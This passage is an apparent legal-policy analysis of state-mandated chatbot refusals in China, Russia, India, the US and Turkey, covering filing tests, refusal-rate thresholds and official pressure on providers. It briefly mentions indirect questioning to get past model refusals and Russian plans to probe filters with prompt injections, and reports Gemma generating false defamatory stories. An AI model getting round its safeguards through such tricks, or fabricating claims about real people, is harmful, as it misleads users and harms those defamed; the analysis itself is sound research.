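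The standard doesn't define "refusal", so it is unclear whether a deflection counts as one. If testers accept a change of subject as a refusal in the must-refuse test, developers have no reason under the rule to tell users that something is missing. A developer can also keep its over-refusal rate low by giving empty answers if testers don't count stock statements as refusals in the must-answer test. An assessor who finds a deflection should not assume that the state asked for that wording, because an open refusal satisfies the rule at least as clearly.

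The test consists of direct questions. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by an analyst who writes as Bit Wise, notes that the May 2024 draft also did not require developers to try to trick the model into answering. A model could pass and still discuss a forbidden subject when asked about it indirectly, so getting an answer that way doesn't prove that the state made no demands about the subject. Bit Wise adds that commercial Chinese models resist simple tricks, and that a service usually closes the chat after a refusal.

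### The legal status of the standard

The T in GB/T means that the standard is recommended and does not bind companies by itself. Both appendices are also labelled "for reference". This matters for refusals because only Appendix B gives the size of each question bank, the samples of 300, and the thresholds of 95% and 5%. The main text contains the 90% requirement for the model's own output and clause 5.2(d), which gives no figure.

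In principle, a provider could reject the test method and show another way that it complies with the Interim Measures. But it would have to persuade the officials who decide on its filing, and the standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation. Bit Wise wrote that the draft might become "de-facto binding", and regarded compliance as necessary but not sufficient for a licence. Providers are legally required to undergo an assessment and file, and the standard matters in practice because regulators use it to decide whether they have met that duty.

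The authorities may not enforce all of the standard. CSET, which translated it, questions in its introduction whether they can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies may use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators.

The doubts are stronger for training data than for refusals. After inspecting filed models and services, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported in December 2026 that more than 60% of the companies it inspected had problems with the origin, labelling or use of their training data, according to Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The bureau also complained that most operators focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" at the expense of other kinds of security. That is a police body's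 general impression rather than a measurement, but it fits the incentives, since a regulator can find forbidden answers by typing questions and has to inspect a company's files to find forbidden training data.

### Filing in practice

Bit Wise described the procedure as it worked around the time of the 2024 draft, and the regulator's later notices are consistent with that account. For a new chatbot it runs roughly as follows:

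1. The provider tests its own service. It may hire an outside agency, but according to industry insiders almost nobody does.
2. It applies through the cyberspace office of its own province or city. It hands over its keyword list, its test questions and its annotation rules, which are the instructions for the people who label training examples.
3. Officials get access to the model before launch and run tests of their own, which may differ from those in the standard.
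4. If they accept the service, it joins the national list. The provider then has to display the model's name and filing number.

An application that only calls a model already on the list goes through a shorter registration with the local office. The Ministry of Public Security said in its December report that a company offering such an application to the public is itself a provider and must register and carry out its own safety assessment. It rejected the view, apparently held by many companies, that they need not register because the model's developer has already filed. A refusal may therefore come from the developer's filing or from a layer that the application's owner added for its own registration.

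Provincial offices often expect more than the standard requires, according to Bit Wise, which relies on advice from NetEase, a Chinese technology company. NetEase recommends a content bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions, where the standard requires 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% on must-refuse questions. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits when developers worry, but its advice is still useful evidence that companies face unpublished demands.

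By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the regulator's announcement, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, as reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

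These totals count only successful filings, leaving out applicants that gave up and those that changed a model after officials rejected an earlier version. Those changes would be the most direct evidence of how filing produces refusals, but normally only the company and the regulator know about them.

A provider that misses any result the standard expects for model output, such as the 95% refusal rate, is found non-compliant on that part of the assessment, but it can adjust the model and test again. It should not open the service to the public without a filing, which the Ministry of Public Security treats as a condition of entry. The ministry stressed in December that filing does not guarantee safety. Providers must repeat their internal assessment after an important update, so a model that once answered a question may stop answering it in its next version.

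An assessor can conveniently start with the filing number. A service that has one went through a procedure in which the provider had to demonstrate refusals, and the filing date narrows down which version of the rules applied. However, the filing number doesn't establish that the question at issue was in the bank of questions the service had to refuse.

### New rules and enforcement in 2026

In April 2026, five government bodies issued separate measures for human-like interaction services, often called companion bots. The measures took effect on 15 July. The news report *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) summarises what these services must not generate. The list again begins with national security, subversion of state power and separatism, and now includes harm to the nation's "honour".

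The rest of the list is about the user's welfare. A companion bot must not encourage or romanticise suicide or self-harm, verbally abuse the user, extract secrets or personal information, or manipulate people into unreasonable decisions. It must not show minors content that could lead them to imitate dangerous behaviour. A refusal to describe a method of suicide and a refusal to discuss Taiwan's independence can therefore be based on the same article, though only the first is obviously connected to public health. An assessor has to identify which category a refusal falls under before judging the rule.

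A chatbot's refusal to answer a factual question, such as one about history, will usually stem from the 2023 Interim Measures rather than the companion rules. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that the companion rules exclude question-answering, customer service, work assistants, education and research unless the service involves sustained emotional interaction. It is less clear which rules apply to a general chatbot with a "friend" mode, because the same model may fall under both.

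Around the time the companion rules took effect, the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the largest Chinese chatbots, announced that they were suspending the chatbots' AI agent features, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The timing suggests that the rules contributed. Counting refusals would miss this effect, because users who lose a whole feature never see a refusal.

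The Cyberspace Administration also ran a campaign against AI misuse. By early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training and output content. In Beijing, officials directed platforms to better detect new variants of banned material.

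This officially confirms that pressure on named chatbots continued after they had filed, but it is weak evidence about any political refusal. The campaign's declared targets were fabricated information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and harm to minors, and the regulator's published examples were of those kinds.

IT之家's report on the police inspections, *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026), reproduces the Ministry of Public Security's recommendations to companies. The ministry recommends that they get better at recognising the intent behind high-risk requests and blocking them, and that they check the user's purpose and label the output for sensitive questions. If providers adopt these recommendations, users might face a different obstacle and have to explain why they want to know something before the chatbot answers. In *Lamont*, the Supreme Court objected to the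 postal rule partly because having to ask would deter readers.

China has no general AI statute. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, announced that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所. For now, the duties that produce refusals rest on "interim" measures issued by ministries and on the wider laws behind them.

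### The government's stated reasons

In a published Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials said that the Interim Measures carried out the leadership's instructions on AI and implemented existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. They also said that generative AI had led to false information, violations of personal information rights, poor data security, and bias and discrimination. The stated aim was to prevent these problems while encouraging the technology, with rules that vary with the type of service and its risk.

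Parts of this account are convincing. The final Measures added a ban on harming the national image and a power to act against services from outside the mainland, but other changes made the rules more lenient than the draft. The government dropped the fines, limited the security review to services for the public, and, as The Decoder reports, replaced requirements to guarantee a result with a duty to take effective measures towards it. The must-answer bank is also hard to explain if the government wanted chatbots to avoid all discussion of China's history and political system, because it limits how often they may refuse questions on these subjects.

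The rules also respond to real problems. The Ministry of Public Security described fake disaster videos, which are cheap to make and spread quickly, and fraudsters who copy voices and identity documents. 聯合新聞網's *中國發布AI擬人化管理辦法 明令不得危害國家安全* reports that officials cited risks to minors, to users' lives and health, and to information security as reasons for the companion rules. Xinhua also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which more than a fifth said they wanted to talk only with AI. Governments elsewhere have the same concerns.

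Critics think these reasons omit the main one, political censorship. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) argues that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. Bit Wise concluded that the 2024 draft put political censorship first, because its keyword library and refusal questions focused on political and discriminatory content and ignored the other risks. The final text has the same focus.

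In its translation of the same draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET describes the main purpose a little more broadly, as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Its examples range from pornography, bullying and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Many governments restrict some of the first three, but the official questions and answers give no separate argument for restricting criticism of the Party. The government's stated case for refusals to produce such criticism depends on its general references to national security and the public interest, and on Article 4's wording on state power, national image and social stability.

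## How Russia's rules bear on chatbots

Russia's older speech laws carry fines and prison terms for what people and companies say about the army, banned organisations or same-sex relationships. They apply whether or not a machine helped to write the words, so every chatbot provider has to take them into account. A separate AI law of July 2026 offers state support to models that the authorities find consistent with Russian law and "traditional values". This check concerns only companies that want the support. Russia has published no requirement like China's that a model refuse 95% of a set of test questions. Because Russia is a party to the ICCPR, Article 19(3) applies directly to both the speech laws and the values check.

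### The speech laws

In March 2022, days after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia created two offences concerning its armed forces. Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who publicly spreads knowingly false information about how they are used, with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases. Article 20.3.3 of the Code of Administrative Offences punishes "discrediting" the armed forces, which becomes a crime if the same person does it again within a year.

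The law's limit to "false" statements gives a chatbot company little protection, because courts have judged falsity by the Defence Ministry's account. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a broadcast about Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops had killed civilians. The Russian government says the killings were staged. A chatbot that described them accurately would be making the same sort of statement for which Yashin was imprisoned.

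None of the speech laws mentions chatbots. On their wording, they seem to reach this far:

| Rule | The chatbot's output | The provider | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False information" about the armed forces | Yes, if a court treats the reply as public | Not the company, but possibly an employee who knew | If she publishes the reply knowing it to be false |
| "Discrediting" the armed forces | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, with fines of up to 1 million roubles | If she publishes the reply |
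| Distributing extremist materials | If it reproduces a listed item | Yes, with fines of up to 1 million roubles | If she distributes the item widely |
| "LGBT propaganda" | If a court finds that it promotes such relationships | Yes, with fines of up to 5 million roubles | If she publishes the reply |
| Searching for extremist materials | No | No | Yes, with a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles |

Russian criminal law applies only to individuals, so a company cannot commit the "false information" offence. A prosecutor would have to show that an employee knew what the chatbot was telling people, and normally nobody reads its answers in advance. Someone who writes an instruction telling the chatbot how to describe Bucha has a weaker claim not to have known, because that person chose the words. It is therefore safer for that person to tell the chatbot to avoid the subject than to have it give an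 accurate account.

A provider would also find it hard to argue that a reply to one user is not public. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Sergei Klokov, who had worked for the city's police, to seven years over things he said in private telephone calls, and a chatbot gives similar answers to millions of people.

"Discrediting" fits a chatbot more easily, since companies can commit the administrative offence and the statement does not have to be false.

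The extremism rules rely partly on a Ministry of Justice register of several thousand banned books, songs, videos and other items. Article 20.29 of the administrative code punishes their mass distribution. A model that reproduces a listed pamphlet creates an obvious risk for its provider, but the risk is less clear if the model only summarises the pamphlet's argument. In November 2023 the Supreme Court also declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation of that name existed. A company trying to comply therefore has to guess which answers about gay rights might count as support for that movement.

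Russia's "LGBT propaganda" ban has covered audiences of every age since December 2022. RTVI's *Тест на патриотизм* (2026) lists three fines on streaming services under the ban, of 1 million roubles for Okko in March 2024, 3 million for Kinopoisk in August 2025 and 3.5 million for Kinopoisk in February 2026. Streaming services choose their catalogues in a way that no one chooses a chatbot's individual replies. Still, Kinopoisk belongs to Yandex, which makes the YandexGPT models, so one of the country's main chatbot companies has been fined twice under the ban.

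The newest rule, Article 13.53 of the administrative code, applies to readers. Since 1 September 2025, it has punished people who deliberately search online for material they know to be extremist and gain access to it. Whether asking a chatbot counts as a "search" is debatable. If the chatbot refuses, the user has not gained access, so a provider could present the refusal as protecting her. The fine is small, but users who fear that their questions are being logged may not ask at all, which leaves no refusal to record.

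Besides the fines that providers face, the Prosecutor General can have a website blocked without a court order over false information about the army. A site owner that repeatedly ignores removal notices also risks penalties that rise with its revenue. A company could not comply with a notice about a chatbot by deleting an answer, as it could a web page, because the model would generate the answer again for the next user. It would have to install a filter or retrain the model. A refusal that followed such a notice would clearly be state-mandated.

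If a chatbot declines to print a pamphlet that is on the extremist list, the refusal is mandated, because the law forbids that output. Most refusals will be harder to classify. A chatbot that declines to discuss Bucha at all, for example, refuses more than the text of Article 207.3 requires, since the text on its face leaves people free to say what is true. The provider chose to refuse more broadly, but had good reason to, given the severity of the law and the way courts apply it.

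### The 2024 complaint about evasive answers

In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council, criticised the AI assistants of Yandex and VK, two of Russia's largest internet companies. He said they dodged questions about Bucha and about Donetsk and Luhansk, eastern Ukrainian regions that Russia claims as its own.

The two companies probably decided for themselves that silence on these subjects was the least dangerous course. An accurate answer could bring a prosecution, and repeating the official version could embarrass them in front of users who did not believe it. A senior official publicly rebuked them for saying nothing, which would be odd if the state had ordered their silence.

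The episode is not evidence of much more than that. Fadeyev's council advises the president and does not regulate internet companies, so he may not have known what the communications regulator or the security services had privately told Yandex and VK. His complaint also does not reveal the companies' motives. They might have made their assistants avoid all political subjects because language models make mistakes. Checking whether the assistants also refuse questions about American or French politics, for example, would help to test that. Researchers have also measured refusals by YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat across many prompts, which is better evidence of a pattern than one official's remarks.

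Fadeyev, like the frustrated user, objected to evasion, but an assistant could have met his objection by repeating the official account of Bucha. If the companies had changed their products under pressure from him, users would have received a false statement instead of a deflection.

### What Federal Law No. 243-FZ says

The AI law has 13 articles. The president signed it in July 2026, and it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) that it applies to "large foundation models". These are programs that were trained on data, perform intellectual tasks at a human level or above, handle many kinds of task, serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters. Thotahewage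 and Tarasenko give YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. The parameter threshold excludes few general chatbots, since the models that businesses now use have three billion parameters or more, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The law then creates two special statuses, "sovereign" and "national". Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out what they have in common:

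- Russian public bodies, or Russian citizens without another nationality, control more than 50% of the votes in the developer.
- The model processes requests and stores data in data centres that are in Russia and have Russian owners.
- The authorities have confirmed that the model complies with Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A Russian developer must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may include foreign components with an open-source licence. Denuo notes that Russian businesses often build on open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A national model built on one of these could inherit refusals that its Chinese developer trained into the weights, so a product that the Russian state had approved might refuse to answer a Russian user's questions about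 Tiananmen because of a Chinese rule.

Developers of models with either status become eligible for financial and other support. They may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent if they obtained a lawful copy or the work is openly accessible. Access to the market may be a larger benefit, because the Government can specify cases in which people may use only sovereign or national models. The bill's explanatory note pointed mainly to state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list of cases may be broader.

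The values condition matters for freedom of expression even though no company has to apply for approved status. The law does not ban other models, including foreign ones, and a provider that does without the status can ignore the check. If the Government allowed only approved models in schools, however, a pupil using the school's system would have no other chatbot to ask. Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026) reports that ANO Digital Economy, which hosted talks on the rules, named education and public services as the first areas for such models. Companies might also find it cheaper to offer everyone the version that passed the check.

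Much of this depends on decisions that the law leaves to the Government, including the support measures, the reserved uses, the procedure for granting status and the method of checking values. The law says that those who break it will be liable, but sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties. It gives these dates:

| Date | What takes effect |
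|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | General organisational provisions |
| 1 March 2027 | Duties of sovereign and national developers, the copyright exception, and rules on labelling AI content |
| 1 September 2032 | End of the transition for models already in use in a reserved sector on 1 March 2027, if their data stay in Russia |

This law cannot have caused a refusal recorded in 2024 or 2025. Companies could have acted in anticipation of it in 2026, when they knew what the condition for status would be.

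### The stricter drafts

The Ministry of Digital Development consulted on a much broader draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on supporting the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2026). That draft would have regulated the whole AI market. It included a ban on cross-border AI solutions, a category of "trusted" models and rules on liability for harm. Denuo reports that the presidential council on civil legislation criticised the draft for contradicting the Civil Code and undermining copyright, and all three elements were dropped.

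Kommersant had seen a preliminary version that was even stricter in some respects. According to its article *Модель поведения*, sovereign and national models would have needed certification from the FSB, the domestic security service, and from FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control. Developers could have trained sovereign models only on datasets compiled in Russia, and every smartphone and tablet would have come with approved models installed. The removal of the training-data restriction matters for refusals because such a restriction can cause gaps that would not show up in any filter or instruction. Also important is the removal of the cross-border ban, which could have cut users off from foreign chatbots altogether.

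Some of this could return. After compulsory labelling of AI content was removed from the text in June, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that rules on cross-border models and responsibility for a model's output had been left to later government acts. The Government can issue these without another vote in parliament.

### The values check

By the start of December 2026 the verification procedure existed only as a draft. The ministry published it on 27 November, with a planned start on 1 March 2027. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* and Interfax's *Разработаны правила развития ИИ в России* (2026) describe the steps:

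1. The developer tests its own model and sends the results to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with a description of the algorithms, components and training.
2. The institute receives access to the model and may send it any number of requests on any subject.
3. The institute issues a finding, which the developer can contest. Without a positive finding the model cannot obtain either status.
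4. The ministry checks the application and seeks the approval of the security agencies.
5. A government commission decides, and the ministry enters successful models in a register that it plans to make public.

Neither account mentions a share of questions that a model must refuse. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the institute would compare the model's answers with test tasks and reference data, partly using other AI models as graders. If the reference answer on Bucha is the Defence Ministry's version, a model that refuses to answer could fail, as could one that tells the truth. The check could then lead models to repeat official statements more often than they refuse.

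The earlier plans put more emphasis on blocking. In August, Vedomosti reported that developers would describe their filters and that laboratories would try to bypass them with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text given to a model. China's standard tests models with direct questions. If the Russian institute keeps the August method, developers will have to make their restrictions work against indirect questions too, which may cause chatbots to refuse more harmless questions.

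The August plans also involved several laboratories, but the November draft names one institute. Market participants had told the newspaper that competing laboratories, a transparent method and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of vague criteria. The draft keeps a way to contest the result. It also provides for publishing the test tasks, though they may change no more than once a year. An assessor could then read what the state asked a model, which is rarely possible in China.

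The values come from Presidential Decree No. 809 of 2022. CNews's *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reproduces the decree's list, which includes human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, collectivism and historical memory. If a user asks whether a conscript may refuse to fight, an answer that explains the conscript's rights supports human rights but may conflict with service to the Fatherland, and the list does not rank the two. Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects at the software company Avandok, told reporters that such categories do not translate directly into technical tasks. The lawyer Dmitry Galantsev feared selective enforcement. A further difficulty is whether "traditional values" can be a lawful ground for restricting speech at all.

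Companies are helping to fill the gap. CNews's *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reports that in August Yandex gave the Government a concept for a national dataset to test models against these values. A source in the ministry also said that Russian companies already had tools to restrict prohibited requests, and that the regulator wanted to use their experience. The test may therefore make state support conditional on refusals that companies first adopted as a precaution under the speech laws, which would make those refusals harder to call voluntary.

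The procedure itself looks inexpensive. The ministry estimates 498 million roubles over six years for up to 1,490 developers, an average of about 334,000 roubles each. But the draft also requires computing clusters of at least one exaflop for national models and four for sovereign ones, which Kommersant compares to the capacity of a supercomputer. Few of those developers are likely to qualify, and the values check will probably matter most to the handful of companies whose chatbots most people use.

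Vladimir Putin said that a model trained on "alien values" quietly suggests those values to people, and that Russia should control the behaviour of its own models. Boris Rapoport, a Kremlin official who works on the analysis of social processes, went further in a speech to political consultants on 2 December. He said the state should build the ideology it wants to promote into AI as soon as possible, according to Vedomosti's *Государство должно встраивать в ИИ идеологию, которую хочет продвигать* (2026). He cited DeepSeek, which he said does not hide that one must not speak badly of the Chinese Communist Party.

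Rapoport does not run the verification and his speech is not an order, but it is useful evidence of purpose if the Government later defends the values check as a matter of security or public order. He also said that 78% of Russians use AI and that 53% of those use foreign models. The check will not apply to foreign models unless the Government reserves a field for approved ones, so for now many Russians can put the same question to a chatbot that does not have to pass it.

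## When informal government pressure counts as a restriction

An official who dislikes a chatbot's answer can criticise the company in public, write to its lawyers or threaten it with an investigation. Criticism alone does not restrict expression under Article 19, but a threat can if it leads the provider to change its chatbot. A user who is then refused the answer loses as much as if parliament had banned it. Criticism and threats are often hard to tell apart because officials rarely make a threat explicit and companies rarely admit that they gave in to one.

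### UN reports and American case law

David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020, addressed informal pressure in two reports to the UN Human Rights Council. In 2016 he wrote that states must not pressure companies into unnecessary or disproportionate interference with expression, whether through laws, policies or "extra-legal means". In 2018 he recommended that states seek to restrict online content only through an order from an independent and impartial judicial authority. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, and their recommendations do not bind states. Neither report gives a test for when a government complaint becomes pressure.

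American courts have been developing such a test since the 1960s. They apply the First Amendment rather than the ICCPR, so an assessor can borrow their reasoning but cannot cite them as authority on Article 19.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban or seize books, but its notices thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done in response. The distributor stopped selling the listed books. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, but the Supreme Court found the scheme unconstitutional because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

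*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their regulatory violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged coercion, which allowed the lawsuit to continue. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* overstates this ruling by describing it as a finding that New York had improperly tried to punish the group's speech. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It considered her wording and tone, her regulatory authority, whether the insurers perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned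 adverse consequences.

The publishers in *Bantam Books* sued over pressure on another company, and the NRA sued over threats to its insurers. These cases help a chatbot user, whose complaint also concerns pressure on someone else.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, shows how such a complaint can fail. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not linked particular removals to particular officials or shown that the same harm was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before some of the contacts with officials. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. A chatbot user likewise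 needs to prove more than that officials were pressuring the industry.

### Five factors

These sources suggest five factors for an assessor to weigh:

| Factor | Closer to persuasion | Closer to coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company | The official can only speak | The official can prosecute, fine or block the company, or can get another body to do it |
| Threat | The official gives reasons and leaves the decision to the company | The official mentions penalties, or cites a law and sets a deadline |
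| Specificity | A general concern, such as unreliable answers | A particular answer or topic that the company must change |
| Publicity | Anyone can read the request and dispute it | The official makes the request in private or asks for secrecy |
| Later behaviour | The chatbot stays the same, or had already changed | The chatbot soon changes in the way the official wanted |

The most important factors are the official's power and the threat, but *Bantam Books* shows that the power can be indirect and the threat polite. An assessor should start from the official's exact words and ask what a sensible company in that position would expect to happen if it did nothing.

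The other factors can be misleading. A specific request may just be a useful report of an error. A public attack allows others to object, but it can frighten a company more than a private letter would, since customers and other officials hear it too. A company that changes its product after a threat may have done so for its own reasons. If the company ignores the threat, the official has still behaved improperly, but the chatbot has not refused any user as a result, so it is difficult to say whose right under Article 19(2) the state restricted.

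### India and Gemini, 2024

In February 2024 an X user posted screenshots of Gemini, Google's chatbot, answering a question about whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist. According to Scroll.in's *What do a minister’s threats against Google’s chatbot mean for AI*, Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of implementing policies that some experts characterised as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, responded on X on 23 February. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that he called the answers "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's rules for online intermediaries and said they also violated several provisions of the criminal code.

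Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue, and that Gemini might not always be reliable on political topics. Chandrasekhar replied that unreliability did not exempt a platform from the law. This was his second such complaint. The previous November, after Gemini's predecessor described a pro-government website as biased, he had said that bias in AI platforms violated the same rules.

His ministry then issued an advisory, dated 1 March. It directed platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI tools in India, and to make sure their tools did not produce unlawful responses, permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry also asked for a report within 15 days and warned of penal consequences. Start-ups objected, and Chandrasekhar said the permission requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry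 replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the instructions on unlawful content, bias and elections.

Between the two versions, on 12 March, Google announced that it was restricting the election-related questions that Gemini would answer in India, where voting began in April. Gemini began sending users to Google Search when they asked about parties and politicians.

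The first four factors are easy to apply. The ministry oversees the rules that Chandrasekhar cited, and under the first advisory it could have kept Gemini off the Indian market. He accused Google of breaking criminal law over one specific answer. All of this happened in public, which made the objections possible but did little to reduce the threat. From 23 February until at least 15 March, Google had good reason to expect trouble if Gemini kept giving that answer.

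The accusation was legally weak. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Scroll.in that Rule 3(1)(b) covers third-party information that a platform hosts, not a chatbot's own answers. Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, said that the rules "don't say anything about bias". This makes the pressure harder to justify, because coercion without a legal basis fails the legality part of the three-part test. The pressure is no less coercive, since a company that doesn't know which rule it has broken can't tell how to comply.

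The evidence on whether the minister's accusation changed Gemini's later behaviour is mixed. In December 2023, two months before the row, Google had announced that it would restrict its chatbot's answers about elections during 2024, starting with the American campaign. The screenshots that angered the minister also showed Gemini declining to answer the same question about Donald Trump. Its refusals about the Indian election may therefore have come from an existing Google policy. The accusation is a more plausible cause of any later refusal to say whether Modi is a fascist, because Gemini had been answering that question and Google said it had addressed the issue.

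### Missouri's letters, 2025

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He alleged that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". He threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices and demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce a curated response. Platformer notes that this demand could cover nearly everything a company has written about training its model.

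An attorney general can investigate and sue, and Bailey said he might do so over a single answer. He did not tell the companies in his letters where to rank Trump, but he made his aim clear by announcing the letters as a way to "push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that his power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten a case to change what chatbots say about Trump. On the first three factors, this is the clearest attempt at coercion among the American cases.

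None of the companies is known to have changed its chatbot because of the letters, so a user would have trouble showing that the letters restricted anything. But Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, says officials often don't need to win such cases, because the documents they obtain may embarrass the company and executives may prefer to appease the officials.

The Verge reported that Bailey's letters seemed to rely on a conservative website's test of six chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot had declined to produce a ranking in that test, but Bailey wrote to Microsoft anyway. A company in that position can't be sure that refusing to answer will satisfy the official. Yandex faced the same uncertainty when Fadeyev complained about its evasive assistant.

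### Senator Blackburn and Gemma, 2025

Gemma is a family of models that Google releases for developers to build on. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated false and defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that language models sometimes generate false information, she replied, "Well, then you need to shut it down." Mchangama writes in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* that Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Google said that it had never intended Gemma for consumers' factual questions, and it kept the model available to developers.

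Mchangama presents this as an example of governments pressuring companies to censor chatbots. The timing and bluntness of the demand support him. But a single senator, who has some influence because she can question Google's executives and propose laws, cannot fine the company or take a product off the market, and the exchange Mchangama quotes mentions no penalty. Google also had its own reasons to act. Its model had generated false accusations against real people, and the activist, Robby Starbuck, had sued the company a week earlier over its AI products' statements about him.

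The episode therefore looks more like persuasion than the Indian and Missouri cases do. A private message linking a bill or an investigation to what Google did with Gemma would change that assessment. The assessment might also change if evidence showed that Google had planned to correct the false answers and closed consumer access only because she insisted. Closing access removed Gemma's accurate answers along with the false ones.

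### The Ankara order against Grok

Turkey dealt with a chatbot's insults more formally. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to users on X with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. On 9 July, an Ankara criminal court granted prosecutors' request to block the content under Turkey's internet law. Yaman Akdeniz, a law professor who tracks such blocks, said the order listed about 50 posts. Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation.

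An assessor doesn't need the five factors to decide whether this was a restriction, because it was a formal order. The assessor can find the legal basis and the blocked content in the order.

But the order blocked posts that Grok had already published. It did not tell xAI which questions Grok must decline in future, so it did not mandate a refusal. If xAI then made Grok avoid the topic of Erdoğan to prevent another order, those refusals would be anticipatory. They would count as mandated if prosecutors had used the criminal investigation to demand them. To determine this, an assessor would have to return to the factors and examine what the prosecutors told the company.

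### The Federal Trade Commission's draft

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to explain when that law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, which it announced on 1 July 2026. Its notice, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the public until 31 July to respond.

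The draft's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies claim, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what the user asks.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect that no undisclosed ideological aim has distorted the answers.
3. A company that steers answers towards such an aim without a clear disclosure may be deceiving its customers, which federal law prohibits.
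4. Federal law may override a state law that requires such steering. The FTC (2026) gives Colorado's AI Act as its example.

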